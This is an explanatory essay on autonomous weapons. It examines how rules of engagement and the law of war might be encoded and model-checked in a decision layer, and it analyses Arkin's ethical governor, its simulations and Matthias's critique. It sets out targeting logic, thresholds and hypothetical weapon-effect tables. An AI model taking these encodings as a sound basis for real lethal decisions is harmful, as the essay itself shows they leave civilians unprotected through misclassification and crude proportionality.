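# Model checking rules of engagement and ethical governors in autonomous weapons

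## Rules for using force and the part of a weapon that applies them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some proposed designs split the weapon's software into two parts. Learned software turns data from cameras, radar or heat sensors into statements about the scene, such as "this vehicle is a military truck". A separate program of explicit rules, the decision layer, uses those statements to determine whether the weapon may use force. A well-known proposal of this kind is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that blocks or changes actions that break stated rules. Explicit rules attract engineers partly because engineers can prove things about them. In model checking, a computer searches every possible run of a finite program, or of a model of the program,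 for a violation of some requirement. If the search finishes without finding a violation, this proves that the program or model searched meets the requirement.

Weapons that select their own targets are already in use, and nothing obliges their makers to follow the design above. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and with a human supervisor who can step in. The definition also covers crude technology such as landmines. Reports from the war in Ukraine describe less confined uses. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reports a Ukrainian arms maker's claim that its drones attacked soldiers near Bakhmut on their own. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig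 KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian investigators, AI chose the final target of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026. The investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Recognising objects is the learned half of the design above, but none of these accounts describes a separate layer of rules, let alone an ethical governor. The word "autonomous" does not imply one either, since the standard definition covers both purely mechanical devices and the most sophisticated AI without assuming any particular design, as Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

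### What the law of war requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, is the body of treaties and customary rules that limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) define its main principles in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, a United Nations research institute's collection of exercises on lethal autonomous weapons. *Distinction* means that the parties must always tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military gain. The principle of *precautions in attack* requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible steps to avoid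 or minimize harm to them. For instance, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it turns out not to be.

These classifications can change over time. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action *and* its destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test, and a hotel may meet it while troops are sleeping there. The ICRC notes that a civilian van taking soldiers to the front is a military objective, but only while it is used that way. A person's status can change even faster. A soldier who surrenders, or who lies wounded and defenceless, is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack that soldier. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection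 only while doing so.

What should an attacker do who cannot tell? Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, has a rule for this: in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. It makes a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, when there is doubt about whether the enemy is using them. So the burden lies on the attacker, and ignorance is never a ground for firing. But the treaty does not say how *much* doubt is enough, and it certainly doesn't give a percentage. The ICRC reads the rule as a call to assess whether the indicators, taken together in the particular situation, are sufficient to warrant an attack. It also holds that nobody can reduce such assessments to numbers for a machine. (The ICRC is arguing for a treaty that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest, and anyone who sets out to build a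 decision layer presumably disagrees with it at least in part.)

All of these duties bind people, not the drone. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must first have assessed every strike it might make throughout the area and period of its operation. A decision layer would be one way for the commander to keep those strikes within the law.

### Orders for one mission

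Soldiers usually work from rules of engagement (ROE) rather than treaties. ROE are orders from a military authority that set when, where and how its forces may use force. They must stay within the law of war and are often narrower. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for US military lawyers, gives reasons for this that have little to do with law. A government worried about world opinion or escalation may forbid targets or weapons that the law allows. A unit abroad on a training exercise may have permission to use force only in self-defence.

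The same chapter separates two grounds for using force, status and conduct. Once the proper US authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members because of who they are, unless they are surrendering or out of the fight through sickness or wounds. Without such a declaration, troops may use force only in response to a hostile act or a show of hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and troops are to judge it from all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time. A programmer could write either rule into a decision layer in a line or two. To apply the status rule, though, the weapon's sensors might only have to pick out a type of vehicle, while to apply the conduct rule they would have to pick out a threat, which depends on what people are going to do next.

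Take a mission simple enough to follow all the way through. A commander sends a drone to attack military supply trucks on a road that passes a village with a clinic. The law protects the clinic. It does not put every truck near the clinic off limits: an attack on a military truck may be lawful there if the expected harm to patients, staff and passers-by is not excessive and the attacker has taken the feasible precautions. That takes weighing. Suppose that the ROE for this mission cut the weighing short. They forbid any attack on a vehicle within 300 metres of a medical facility, and any attack while a civilian is within 100 metres of the vehicle. These orders are stricter than the law in some respects, and they are much easier to program, since a computer can compare distances and has no obvious way to weigh a patient against a truckload of shells. (They do not abolish the legal duties, of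 course. A strike that satisfies both distances could still be unlawful for some other reason.)

### One engagement, step by step

A vehicle comes down the road. In a weapon with a decision layer, roughly this happens:

1. The camera delivers an image, which to the software is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each point. Other sensors supply the drone's own position and its distance from the vehicle.
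2. A classifier processes the part of the image that contains the vehicle. A classifier is a learned program that assigns sensor data to a category; its developers do not write down what a truck looks like, but adjust the program on a large number of labelled examples until its answers mostly match the labels. Its output here is the label "military truck" with a confidence score of 0.93. The remaining 0.07 goes to "commercial truck", "ambulance" and so on.
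3. The software compares the score with a threshold that the designers have chosen, say 0.90. Since 0.93 is higher, it records the statement "the vehicle is a military truck" as true. A statement that the decision layer treats as simply true or false is a predicate. The rule needs two more of them. From the vehicle's estimated position and a stored map, the software computes that the clinic is 420 metres away, so "the vehicle is near a medical facility" is false. A second classifier, trained to find people, has found nobody close by, so "a civilian is near the vehicle" is false as well.
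4. The decision layer applies its rule: allow force only if the vehicle is a military truck, is not near a medical facility, and has no civilian near it.
5. All the conditions hold, and the result is permission. With the truck 200 metres from the clinic, the result would have been refusal, whatever the classifier's score.
6. Permission goes to the actuator, the hardware that carries out the action, in this case the mechanism that releases a munition. The design must leave no other route to the actuator, or the rule protects nobody.

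*Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, describes a similar but cruder division between perceiving and deciding. Israel's Iron Dome interceptor system locates an object by radar, then uses information such as its speed and direction to decide whether to engage it. A driverless car detects the road and then has to act on what it has detected. These examples give some support for treating perceiving and deciding as separate steps, but only weak support for the claim that real weapons keep them in separate programs with a clean list of predicates in between, which the rest of the argument needs.

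Step 3 removes the doubt by turning the score into a predicate that is either true or false. If the score had been 0.85, the predicate would have been false and the drone would have held its fire, so the threshold works somewhat like the legal presumption of civilian status. This is reasonable up to a point, but legal doubt depends on everything the attacker knows or could feasibly find out, while the score depends on one image and the examples the developers happened to collect. A score of 0.93 does not guarantee that the label is right, or even that labels with that score are right 93 times in 100. The decision layer in this example has no access to the score, so it would treat 0.93 and 0.999 the same way.

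Now suppose that the truck belongs to a food wholesaler. This is not a far-fetched mistake. Among the adverse conditions that Persi Paoli and colleagues offer to people designing exercises is that military cargo trucks resemble commercial freight vehicles, and the ICRC warns that a weapon meant for the utility trucks of enemy soldiers could strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Run through the steps again with the wholesaler's truck and the same score. The predicates have the same values, the rule is the same, and the drone releases its munition. Nothing has gone wrong in the decision layer. (The classifier isn't the only possible culprit, either. If the villagers moved their clinic last week and the map is a month old, "near a medical facility" may be false in the software and true on the ground.)

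### What an exhaustive search can cover

Three true-or-false predicates have eight possible combinations, and exactly one of them leads to permission. Anyone can write out all eight and confirm that the drone never gets permission while "near a medical facility" is true. Twenty predicates have 1,048,576 combinations, which are too many to check by hand but easy for a computer. A realistic decision layer also stores information, such as whether the operator has withdrawn authority or how many munitions are left. The search therefore has to follow sequences of states as well as single ones, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. A program can still check them all if the number of states is finite and not too large. This gives much stronger assurance than testing, where engineers try some cases and hope that the others behave similarly.

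The classifier, by contrast, has too many possible inputs for any computer ever to check one at a time. Even a black-and-white picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible levels of brightness per pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

Size alone does not rule out proof, though. Researchers can prove some facts about learned classifiers without checking every possible input, for instance that no slight change in brightness will alter the label on one particular picture. The harder problem is specifying what to prove. The requirement for the decision layer was easy to state, namely that it never give permission while the clinic predicate is true. For a classifier of people, the requirement would have to be something like "whenever the label is 'combatant', the picture shows a combatant", and nobody has a definition of "combatant"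 in terms of pixels.

"Combatant" is a legal status, and the ICRC argues that applying the legal definitions requires judgements of context and value that resist reduction to a formula. In one of its examples, a civilian carries weapons out of a military base. If the motive is private gain, this is theft, and the civilian remains protected from attack. If the aim is to help the other side, it is direct participation in hostilities, and the civilian is a lawful target for that time. In another example, one soldier is laying down a rifle to surrender while another is about to shoulder one and shoot, and for a moment the sensors may register much the same movement. If two scenes produce the same pixels but differ legally, a classifier that works from those pixels alone cannot be right about both. More training data would not help, though better sensors or a longer look might in some cases.

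Objects are easier to classify than people, and some are much easier. The ICRC itself accepts that a weapon built to react to the signature of a particular type of military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. A supply truck is harder to classify than the submarine but easier than the person with the stolen weapons. Even for the submarine, the developers have only a set of examples and a record of how the classifier performed on them. Like other test results, this is evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will be right in the next case.

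The engineers who built the drone over the village might prove that, in every state, its decision layer never permits the use of force unless "military truck" is true and "near a medical facility" is false. This would show that the decision layer applies the rules correctly to the labels it receives. It would not show that the labels are correct, so whether the vehicle on the road is a military truck would be as uncertain as before.

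## How the proposed ethical governor decides whether a weapon may fire

Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on the ethical governor from about 2007, with US Army funding. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of programs that reason explicitly about ethics, reports that researchers generally credit the group with the first implementation of such reasoning. The prototype ran in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions, where it governed the weapons of a simulated drone. Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in a passage that Schneier (2008) reproduces in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

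The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, a mechanical device that kept the engine running within set limits. In Arkin's version, the robot's ordinary control software takes the place of the engine. It finds targets, plans a route and proposes actions. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as more or less a "bolt-on component" between that software and the actuators. Every proposal to use lethal force must pass through the governor, which allows it, replaces it with a permitted alternative, or blocks it, in which case the drone continues its mission.

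The proposed governor must ensure that no response ρ from P<sub>l-unethical</sub>, the set of all unethical lethal responses, ever reaches the actuators. This requirement has almost no content until someone specifies which responses belong to the set, and most of the design is devoted to specifying them.

Placing the governor at the end makes it easier to prove things about it, because the engineers need not trust the software upstream. In the simulations, the control software is deliberately designed to propose an attack on every enemy it recognises, and the governor has to stop the unlawful attacks.

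### What reaches the governor

The governor's inputs are the proposed action, the drone's perception, outside intelligence, a set of thresholds and a set of rules. For each candidate target, the perception system outputs a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ is a measure of certainty, such as the confidence score of 0.93 in the village mission. Each class has a threshold τ, set before the mission. If λ is below τ, the target is not "sufficiently discriminated", in the group's phrase, and the drone may not attack it.

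Since τ is set for each target class and mission, a commander could require 0.90 before an attack on trucks and 0.99 before an attack on people on foot. Raising τ reduces strikes on the wrong targets but also prevents more strikes on the right ones. If a drone falls short of τ, Arkin and his co-authors suggest that it could manoeuvre to get a better look.

Outside intelligence would arrive over the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network, and might confirm or contradict the camera data. The group expected to combine the two with a probabilistic method but had not chosen one when it built the prototype. This gap matters because the software compares the combined certainty with τ.

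A module called the evidence generator then turns this material into logical assertions, such as that the target is inside the permitted area or close to a medical facility. It posts them on a "blackboard", a shared store read by the half of the governor that applies the rules. The generator recomputes the assertions each time the control software proposes an action, so a soldier who drops his rifle between two cycles could in principle stop counting as a combatant in time. As in the village mission, the rules do not use the score, only the assertion "TargetDiscriminated", which is either true or false.

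### What a rule contains

The group calls its rules constraints. A constraint is a small record, and the prohibition that protects cultural property looks roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
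| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field groups constraints into classes such as discrimination and proportionality, only to set the order in which the software processes them. The two descriptions are written for people, so the operator can read why the governor blocked an attack. Only the type, the active flag and the logical form affect whether the drone fires, so if the English and the formula disagree, the governor follows the formula.

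In this example, the description forbids attacks on cultural property, while the formula forbids attacks on any target near cultural property. The formula is stricter, which may well be wise, but someone had to choose it, and someone also has to decide how many metres count as near.

The first half of the formula is also odd. If the drone has not identified the target, "TargetDiscriminated" is false, which makes the whole formula false, so the governor finds no violation. This does no harm here, because an earlier check has already stopped any attack on an unidentified target. But if a programmer copied the formula into a system with a different order of checks, the rule would stop protecting the museum whenever the drone had not identified the target.

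The proposed design stores constraints from the law of war in long-term memory, where they persist from mission to mission, and the ROE for the current mission in short-term memory. Changing anything in long-term memory requires "two-key" permission, as opening a bank vault does.

### The order of the checks

The governor entertains lethal force only while someone has authorised it, a military need for it exists, and a person has accepted responsibility. It then works through the following:

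1. It checks whether the target is sufficiently discriminated. If not, the drone does not fire.
2. It evaluates every active prohibition. All of them must be false, and a single true one blocks the attack.
3. It evaluates the obligations, which come from the mission's ROE. An example is "Enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one must be true.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of other damage.
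5. If the search succeeds, a gate in front of the actuators, the "lethality permitter", lets the attack proceed. If a rule has stood in the way, the gate turns the action into something non-lethal, and the governor reports the rule to the planning software so that the robot or its commander can try something else.

In symbols, with D for discrimination, F for prohibitions, O for obligations and P for a successful proportionality search, the drone may fire only if

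D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist that the drone should attack a lawful target only if an obligation in its orders requires it to. Before launch, the operator must read each obligation, tick it off and finally type a name to accept responsibility. If the drone later kills someone, blame can then be traced to a particular order and the person who signed for it.

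The formula also shows that a drone with no obligations never fires, while one with no prohibitions fires more and the program gives no warning, which is presumably why long-term memory needs two keys. Perception errors have the same asymmetry. If the drone fails to recognise a truck, it won't attack the truck, but if it fails to notice a hospital, the prohibition that protects the hospital stays false and the attack may go ahead.

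The algorithm checks for surrender or wounds only after a prohibition has blocked an attack. If a target it identified earlier has surrendered or is wounded, the software changes the person's status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Surrender therefore protects a soldier only if the rule set includes a prohibition that surrender makes true and the perception software can detect the surrender.

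The pseudocode that the group published in 2009 has a worse problem. After the obligations, it optimises proportionality and then engages the target, with no branch for a search that finds nothing acceptable. The accompanying explanation makes clear that the governor should suppress the attack in that case, and Arkin and colleagues later added the missing branch. But a weapon programmed exactly as the earlier version was printed would fire even after failing to find a proportionate strike. A model checker would find that run at once if somebody had stated the requirement it violates.

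Operators can overrule the governor. In Arkin and colleagues' paper on responsibility, an override reverses whatever the governor has set, because the final permission to fire is the "exclusive or" of the governor's setting and the operator's override. One person can change "fire" to "do not fire" without explanation, but changing "do not fire" to "fire" takes two authorised people, and the system sends a record to lawyers inside the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues do not recommend overriding the governor to allow firing, and add that it may be wise to leave the option out.

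An override that flips the governor's setting is a risky emergency stop. Suppose the operator flips "fire" to "do not fire", and a second later the governor detects a hospital and changes its own setting to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it flips the new setting to "fire". The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software applies it to the result as well as to the operator's command.

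### How the governor handles proportionality

For proportionality, the group uses the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that the attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as the harm is proportionate. Walzer also requires the attacker to actively try to keep civilian casualties as low as possible. The governor implements this principle as a search by a module called the collateral damage estimator.

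The estimator needs to know what each weapon does. The group invented figures for the purpose, among them these for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius for combatant casualties | Radius for noncombatant casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
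| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The estimator starts with the weapon most effective against the target. It checks the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target and rejects any that would violate a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates what the group calls "carnage", a total based on damage to buildings and casualties of every kind, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is acceptable, the search ends. If not, or if no position remains, the estimator moves on to a less effective weapon. It reports failure when it runs out of weapons.

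A second invented table sets how much collateral damage the governor allows, based on the target's "military necessity" from 1 to 5. It allows none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Since "high" is the top category, the table can never stop an attack on a level 5 target. Under the law, however, the expected civilian harm can be excessive no matter how valuable the target is. The designers call the values purely hypothetical, and a real army could fill in the table differently. But proving that the software follows the table would not show that the table is lawful.

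*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* says the governor must ensure that force is proportional. Another survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), holds that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality. The second view seems closer to the truth, because the drone looks up its answer in a table. A human filled in that table, weighing lives against military gain before anyone knew what the particular scene would look like. The estimator may try many more release positions than a pilot would have time to consider, which helps with precautions in attack but much less with deciding whether the remaining harm is too much.

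### A funeral and a convoy

The group demonstrated the governor on simulated missions, two of which it described in detail. In both, a fixed-wing drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route and searches for tanks, small convoys and gatherings of enemy soldiers. It may attack only inside two "kill zones" that the commander marked out in advance. One contains a cemetery, and the other contains a hospital and an apartment building. The expected targets are all of low importance, so each has a military necessity of 2.

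In the cemetery scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the control software proposes to attack them. The evidence generator posts that the target is discriminated, is a muster (a gathering of troops), is within the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark, a category that here includes cemeteries. This makes both halves of the cultural-property formula true, so the governor suppresses the attack without checking the obligations or choosing a weapon, and reports which rule was responsible.

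The scenario is loosely based on the US military's decision not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, which the Associated Press reported in September 2006. Arkin and colleagues also used that decision as the correct answer when they tested the component that briefs operators before a mission. The governor reaches the same result, but through a rule about the place rather than the mourners. If the funeral had been held in an open field, the cultural-property rule would not have applied, and protection for any civilians there would have depended on the damage estimate.

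In the convoy scenario, the governor permits the attack. The drone identifies an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies, because the hospital rule, unlike the cemetery rule, evidently forbids damaging the building but not firing near it. The obligation to engage enemy convoys does apply, so the estimator begins its search with the GBU-12. It rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, since damage to the latter would be more harm than a target of this importance justifies. It eventually finds a position that spares both buildings, although the taxi is still in the danger area and anyone in it may die.

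For buildings, the estimator used the circle for structural damage, which has a radius of 500 feet (about 150 metres). The circle for noncombatant casualties has a radius of 2,000 feet (about 610 metres), but the governor does not test buildings against it. It only adds the expected casualties to the total that it tries to keep low. A hospital 600 feet from the explosion would pass the strict test, although by the group's own figures people can be hurt at more than three times that distance. In the village mission, the clinic was 420 metres from the truck. If the drone dropped a GBU-12 on the truck, the clinic would be well outside the structural radius but well inside the noncombatant radius.

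In the taxi example, the estimator also never considered the Hellfires, because it minimises carnage for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that passes. By the invented figures, and if the shots were independent, four Hellfires would have had a 59% chance of destroying the convoy (1 − 0.8⁴), with danger to noncombatants only within 20 feet of each impact. That chance may have been too low, but a commander might want to make that judgement, and the algorithm does not offer the choice.

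### What the simulations leave open

Both simulations came out as the designers intended, which shows that the parts work together and that the rules can both stop and allow attacks. The simulations are weak evidence for anything more, because the designers picked the scenes, and in each scene the drone had correctly identified the enemy, the landmarks and even the taxi before the governor did anything. The designers also offered no formal proof that the governor blocks every forbidden attack, and two runs cannot establish that. Arkin and colleagues describe their constraints as "proof of concept only".

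In 2009 the governor's designers called accurate target discrimination, with a measure of its uncertainty, "a major assumption of this research". Arkin and colleagues repeated the assumption in 2012 and conceded that in most situations such discrimination was beyond the state of the art. They expected machines to surpass people eventually because of faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points at once. Software has since become far better at recognising objects, so part of this optimism looks justified, but that does not show that the assumption now holds for legal categories. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises the governor mainly over the classification of people and situations, on much the same grounds as the ICRC.

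The group did build one component for the case where the drone's estimates turn out wrong. After each strike, the "ethical adaptor" compares the damage that the estimator predicted with the damage that the drone's sensors, ground forces or other sources report. If the real damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a number called guilt:

guilt = a(β − θ)

Here β grows with the casualties and the excess damage, θ is a threshold specific to the robot, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. As guilt accumulates, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first. If guilt reaches a maximum, the adaptor switches off all weapons until people have reviewed the mission. In one simulation, the drone drops a bomb after estimating that no civilians will be harmed. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, and the guilt value rises.

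*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for dependable machines. It criticizes ethical governors for judging individual actions or short plans, and offers a running total of deviations as an improvement. The criticism is fair to the governor alone, but Arkin's adaptor already kept such a total. However, the adaptor reacts only after people have died and someone has counted the deaths. Its scaling factor a is also lower for important missions, so the same two deaths would add less guilt.

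### Matthias's objection

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who worked as a software developer for over a decade, argues that the whole concept is a mistake. He compares the ethical governor to the steam engine governor it is named after. A steam engine's owner wants the governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may wreck itself, but the people who design and operate a war robot may gain when its ethical governor fails to restrain it. Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposes. He also rejects the metaphor's implication that morality consists of correcting deviations from a reference action, which he says leaves no place for conscience or dissent. Finally, he argues that the proposal conflates laws, rules of just war, ROE and moral rules, which have different properties.

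In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias says that a closed circle of military officials writes the ROE and answers to no democratic body. He argues that an impartial rule would sometimes favour the enemy, which no army wants, and questions whether anyone outside the laboratory has ever read the code. He also takes an example from Arkin's own book, the ROE for the Kosovo conflict. One of these rules protects civilians and civilian objects, but another makes enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets, which he reads as including civilian airliners. He also points to people under the Third Reich who saved lives by refusing orders that a robot would have obeyed.

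Defenders of the governor would do best to drop the word "ethical", since a machine can be useful without moral understanding, as a speed limiter on a lorry is. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, mention the difference between a moral entity and a "rule-conformist", and a defender can settle for the second. Arkin himself seems to lean this way in a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, where autonomy means only that people delegate decisions to a machine they have programmed in advance, with no free will or moral agency involved. In a civilian use that illustrates the point, Arkin and a colleague adapted the architecture for a small robot that applies rules from occupational therapy manuals and steps in when dealings between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers go wrong. MacIntosh (2017) goes further and argues that the highest ideals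 of law and morality call for handing their enforcement to machines.

This reply answers much of the objection. The Kosovo rules do not leave the governor unable to decide, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation. If the software recognises the aircraft as civilian, the drone does not fire. The governor checks an action before it happens and does not correct it afterwards, so the picture of morality as a feedback loop fits its name better than its mechanism. The adaptor is closer to what Matthias has in mind. The governor can also refuse orders, in a sense. Arkin and colleagues ask whether a lethal robot may refuse an unethical order, and answer with an "unequivocal yes".

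But a governor can refuse only what someone has programmed it to refuse. The people Matthias admires disobeyed their own state, and a criminal government would be unlikely to prohibit its own crimes. Matthias is also criticizing a position that people did hold. In its description of Arkin's 2009 book on the project, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the publisher promises an "artificial conscience", which is much more than a speed limiter. On the same page, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey recommends the book but says he disagrees with Arkin about the value of giving a robot an artificial conscience.

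The clash of interests is the strongest remaining part of the objection. Matthias wants public code, democratic approval, and independent builders in place of the military. Explicit rules at least make some of this possible. Arkin and colleagues keep learned components out of the ethical parts of the architecture so that people can inspect them, and in his chapter for UNODA, Arkin calls formal verification crucial and puts any use in battle a decade or two away. An outside body with access to the rules could check them without trusting the programmers. It would still need the army's consent, and it would have to check more than the rules, because an army could make its drones fire more often by lowering τ without changing any prohibition.

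## Writing laws and rules of engagement as formulas

The commander in the village mission ordered the drone, in plain English, not to attack a vehicle within 300 metres of a medical facility. Before a computer can check that order, someone has to decide what its words refer to in the software. "Attack" could mean the moment the drone releases a munition or the moment the munition lands. The 300 metres could start at the clinic's outer wall or at a single point on the map, and for a large hospital the difference may exceed 100 metres. "Medical facility" will in practice mean an entry in a database. Once the programmers have settled these points, they can express the order as a relation between predicates and choose a logic to write it in.

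### One order in three logics

Propositional logic joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". In this logic, the order becomes

fire → ¬near_medical

where the arrow means "if … then" and near_medical is true whenever the measured distance is below 300 metres. The formula is false in just one case, when the drone fires while near_medical is true. A drone that never takes off satisfies it perfectly.

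Deontic logic adds operators for duties: O(a) means that act a is obligatory, P(a) that it is permissible and F(a) that it is forbidden. Each can define the others, since forbidding an act is the same as obliging someone not to do it. The order is now

near_medical → F(fire)

This version stays true even if the drone fires near the clinic, just as a speed limit stays in force while someone is breaking it. That matters for orders about what to do after a breach. Suppose the ROE also require a report of any strike near a clinic. If the software stores the propositional ban as a fact and then records that the drone fired there, its facts contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. The deontic ban and the record of the breach can stand side by side, so the duty to report can take effect. (Standard deontic logic has well-known puzzles of its own about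 duties that arise from a breach, so this is an improvement and not a cure.)

Computers can reason with such formulas. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) demonstrates this by translating deontic formulas into description logic, a logic of classes and the relations between them, and then applying a theorem prover called Hyper. It also mentions an example in which two surgical robots follow ethical codes written in deontic logic. Arkin's governor uses a simpler logic in which each constraint is labeled "prohibition" or "obligation" and the rest is propositional.

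Temporal logic deals with whole runs of a system and adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The clinic rule becomes

always (fire → ¬near_medical)

which applies the ban at every moment of the mission. Temporal logic is more useful for orders that involve a before and an after, such as "once the operator withdraws authority, do not fire until the operator restores it":

always (withdrawn → (¬fire until restored))

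Logicians use two versions of "until", and choosing the wrong one changes the meaning of the order. The strong version requires the operator to restore authority at some point, so it is false if the operator never does, even if the drone rightly holds its fire for the rest of the mission. The order needs the weak version, which allows for the operator never restoring authority.

The clinic rule can also hold when the drone fires even though the truck will be close to the clinic when the munition lands. Suppose the truck is 420 metres from the clinic and driving towards it at 15 metres per second, and the munition takes 20 seconds to arrive. The formula holds at release, but the truck is 120 metres from the clinic at impact. An engineer could strengthen the rule so that near_medical must stay false for 30 seconds after the drone fires, and could check a recorded or simulated run against it.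 But the drone cannot evaluate that rule when deciding whether to fire, because those 30 seconds are still in the future. It would need a predicate that forecasts the truck's position.

### Easy and hard predicates

Zones, times and authorisations translate well. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, builds its orders for robots largely out of them. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, require every ethical constraint to be a question with a definite yes or no answer, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area or inside its time window. The answer may come from a human supervisor, a simulation or the robot's own sensors. An order of this kind might read

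fire → (in_zone ∧ in_time_window ∧ authorised)

and a position, a clock and a record of messages from the operator are enough to evaluate it.

Other words in the law are just as easy to write into a formula but far harder to define. The formula "hostile_intent → P(fire)" is valid, but it doesn't specify when hostile_intent is true. Soldiers at a checkpoint might replace hostile_intent with "the vehicle has passed two warning signs and is still accelerating", which a computer can check. But this condition also covers a frightened driver who cannot read the signs, and it misses an attacker who drives slowly.

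Armies sometimes use a number to decide whether civilian harm is excessive. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models make targeting decisions, takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from the non-combatant casualty value, a concept in US military doctrine. If the limit is three, the formula is "expected civilian deaths ≤ 3", and somebody has to estimate the deaths. A strike that would probably kill one bystander to destroy one empty lorry satisfies the formula but may still be excessive for so small a gain. Setting a different limit for each target comes closer to the law, but a commander still has to weigh the harm against the gain beforehand, as with the governor's table.

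"Feasible precautions" is hard to translate into a formula for another reason. The law requires every feasible precaution, and what is feasible depends on the options available that day. A programmer can write a checklist: give a warning, take a second look, wait for the road to clear. But if a patrol happens to be on a hill with a clear view of the truck, the obvious precaution may be to ask the patrol, and the drone can satisfy the formula without doing so.

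Brutzman and colleagues concede part of this in their 2013 paper, calling the concerns behind proportionality "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable". They are more optimistic about distinction. They write that engineers can straightforwardly program an unmanned vehicle never to target civilians, but they set aside the general problems of recognising who is who, which make up most of the difficulty.

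### Exceptions and conflicts

Orders often conflict. If an enemy truck is 200 metres from a clinic, "engage enemy trucks" requires an attack and "do not attack within 300 metres of a medical facility" forbids it. In standard deontic logic, no act can be both obligatory and forbidden, so the two orders are inconsistent until someone ranks them. Arkin's governor ranks every prohibition above every obligation, so it blocks the attack.

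Exceptions are harder. Suppose the commander rewrites the ROE like this: "Do not attack while a civilian is within 100 metres, or within 300 metres of a medical facility, unless the vehicle is firing on friendly troops." Let C stand for a civilian nearby, M for a medical facility nearby and T for firing on troops. The exception may apply to both bans:

forbidden = (C ∨ M) ∧ ¬T

or only to the one about medical facilities:

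forbidden = C ∨ (M ∧ ¬T)

Now a truck with a mounted machine gun stops 200 metres from the clinic and opens fire on a patrol, with a child 50 metres away. C, M and T are all true. The first formula is false, so under it the ROE do not forbid the attack, but the second is true, so under that one they do. The two formulas agree in six of the eight possible combinations and differ only when the truck is firing and a civilian is near, which is when the answer matters most. A programmer who does not notice that the English sentence fits both formulas will still pick one.

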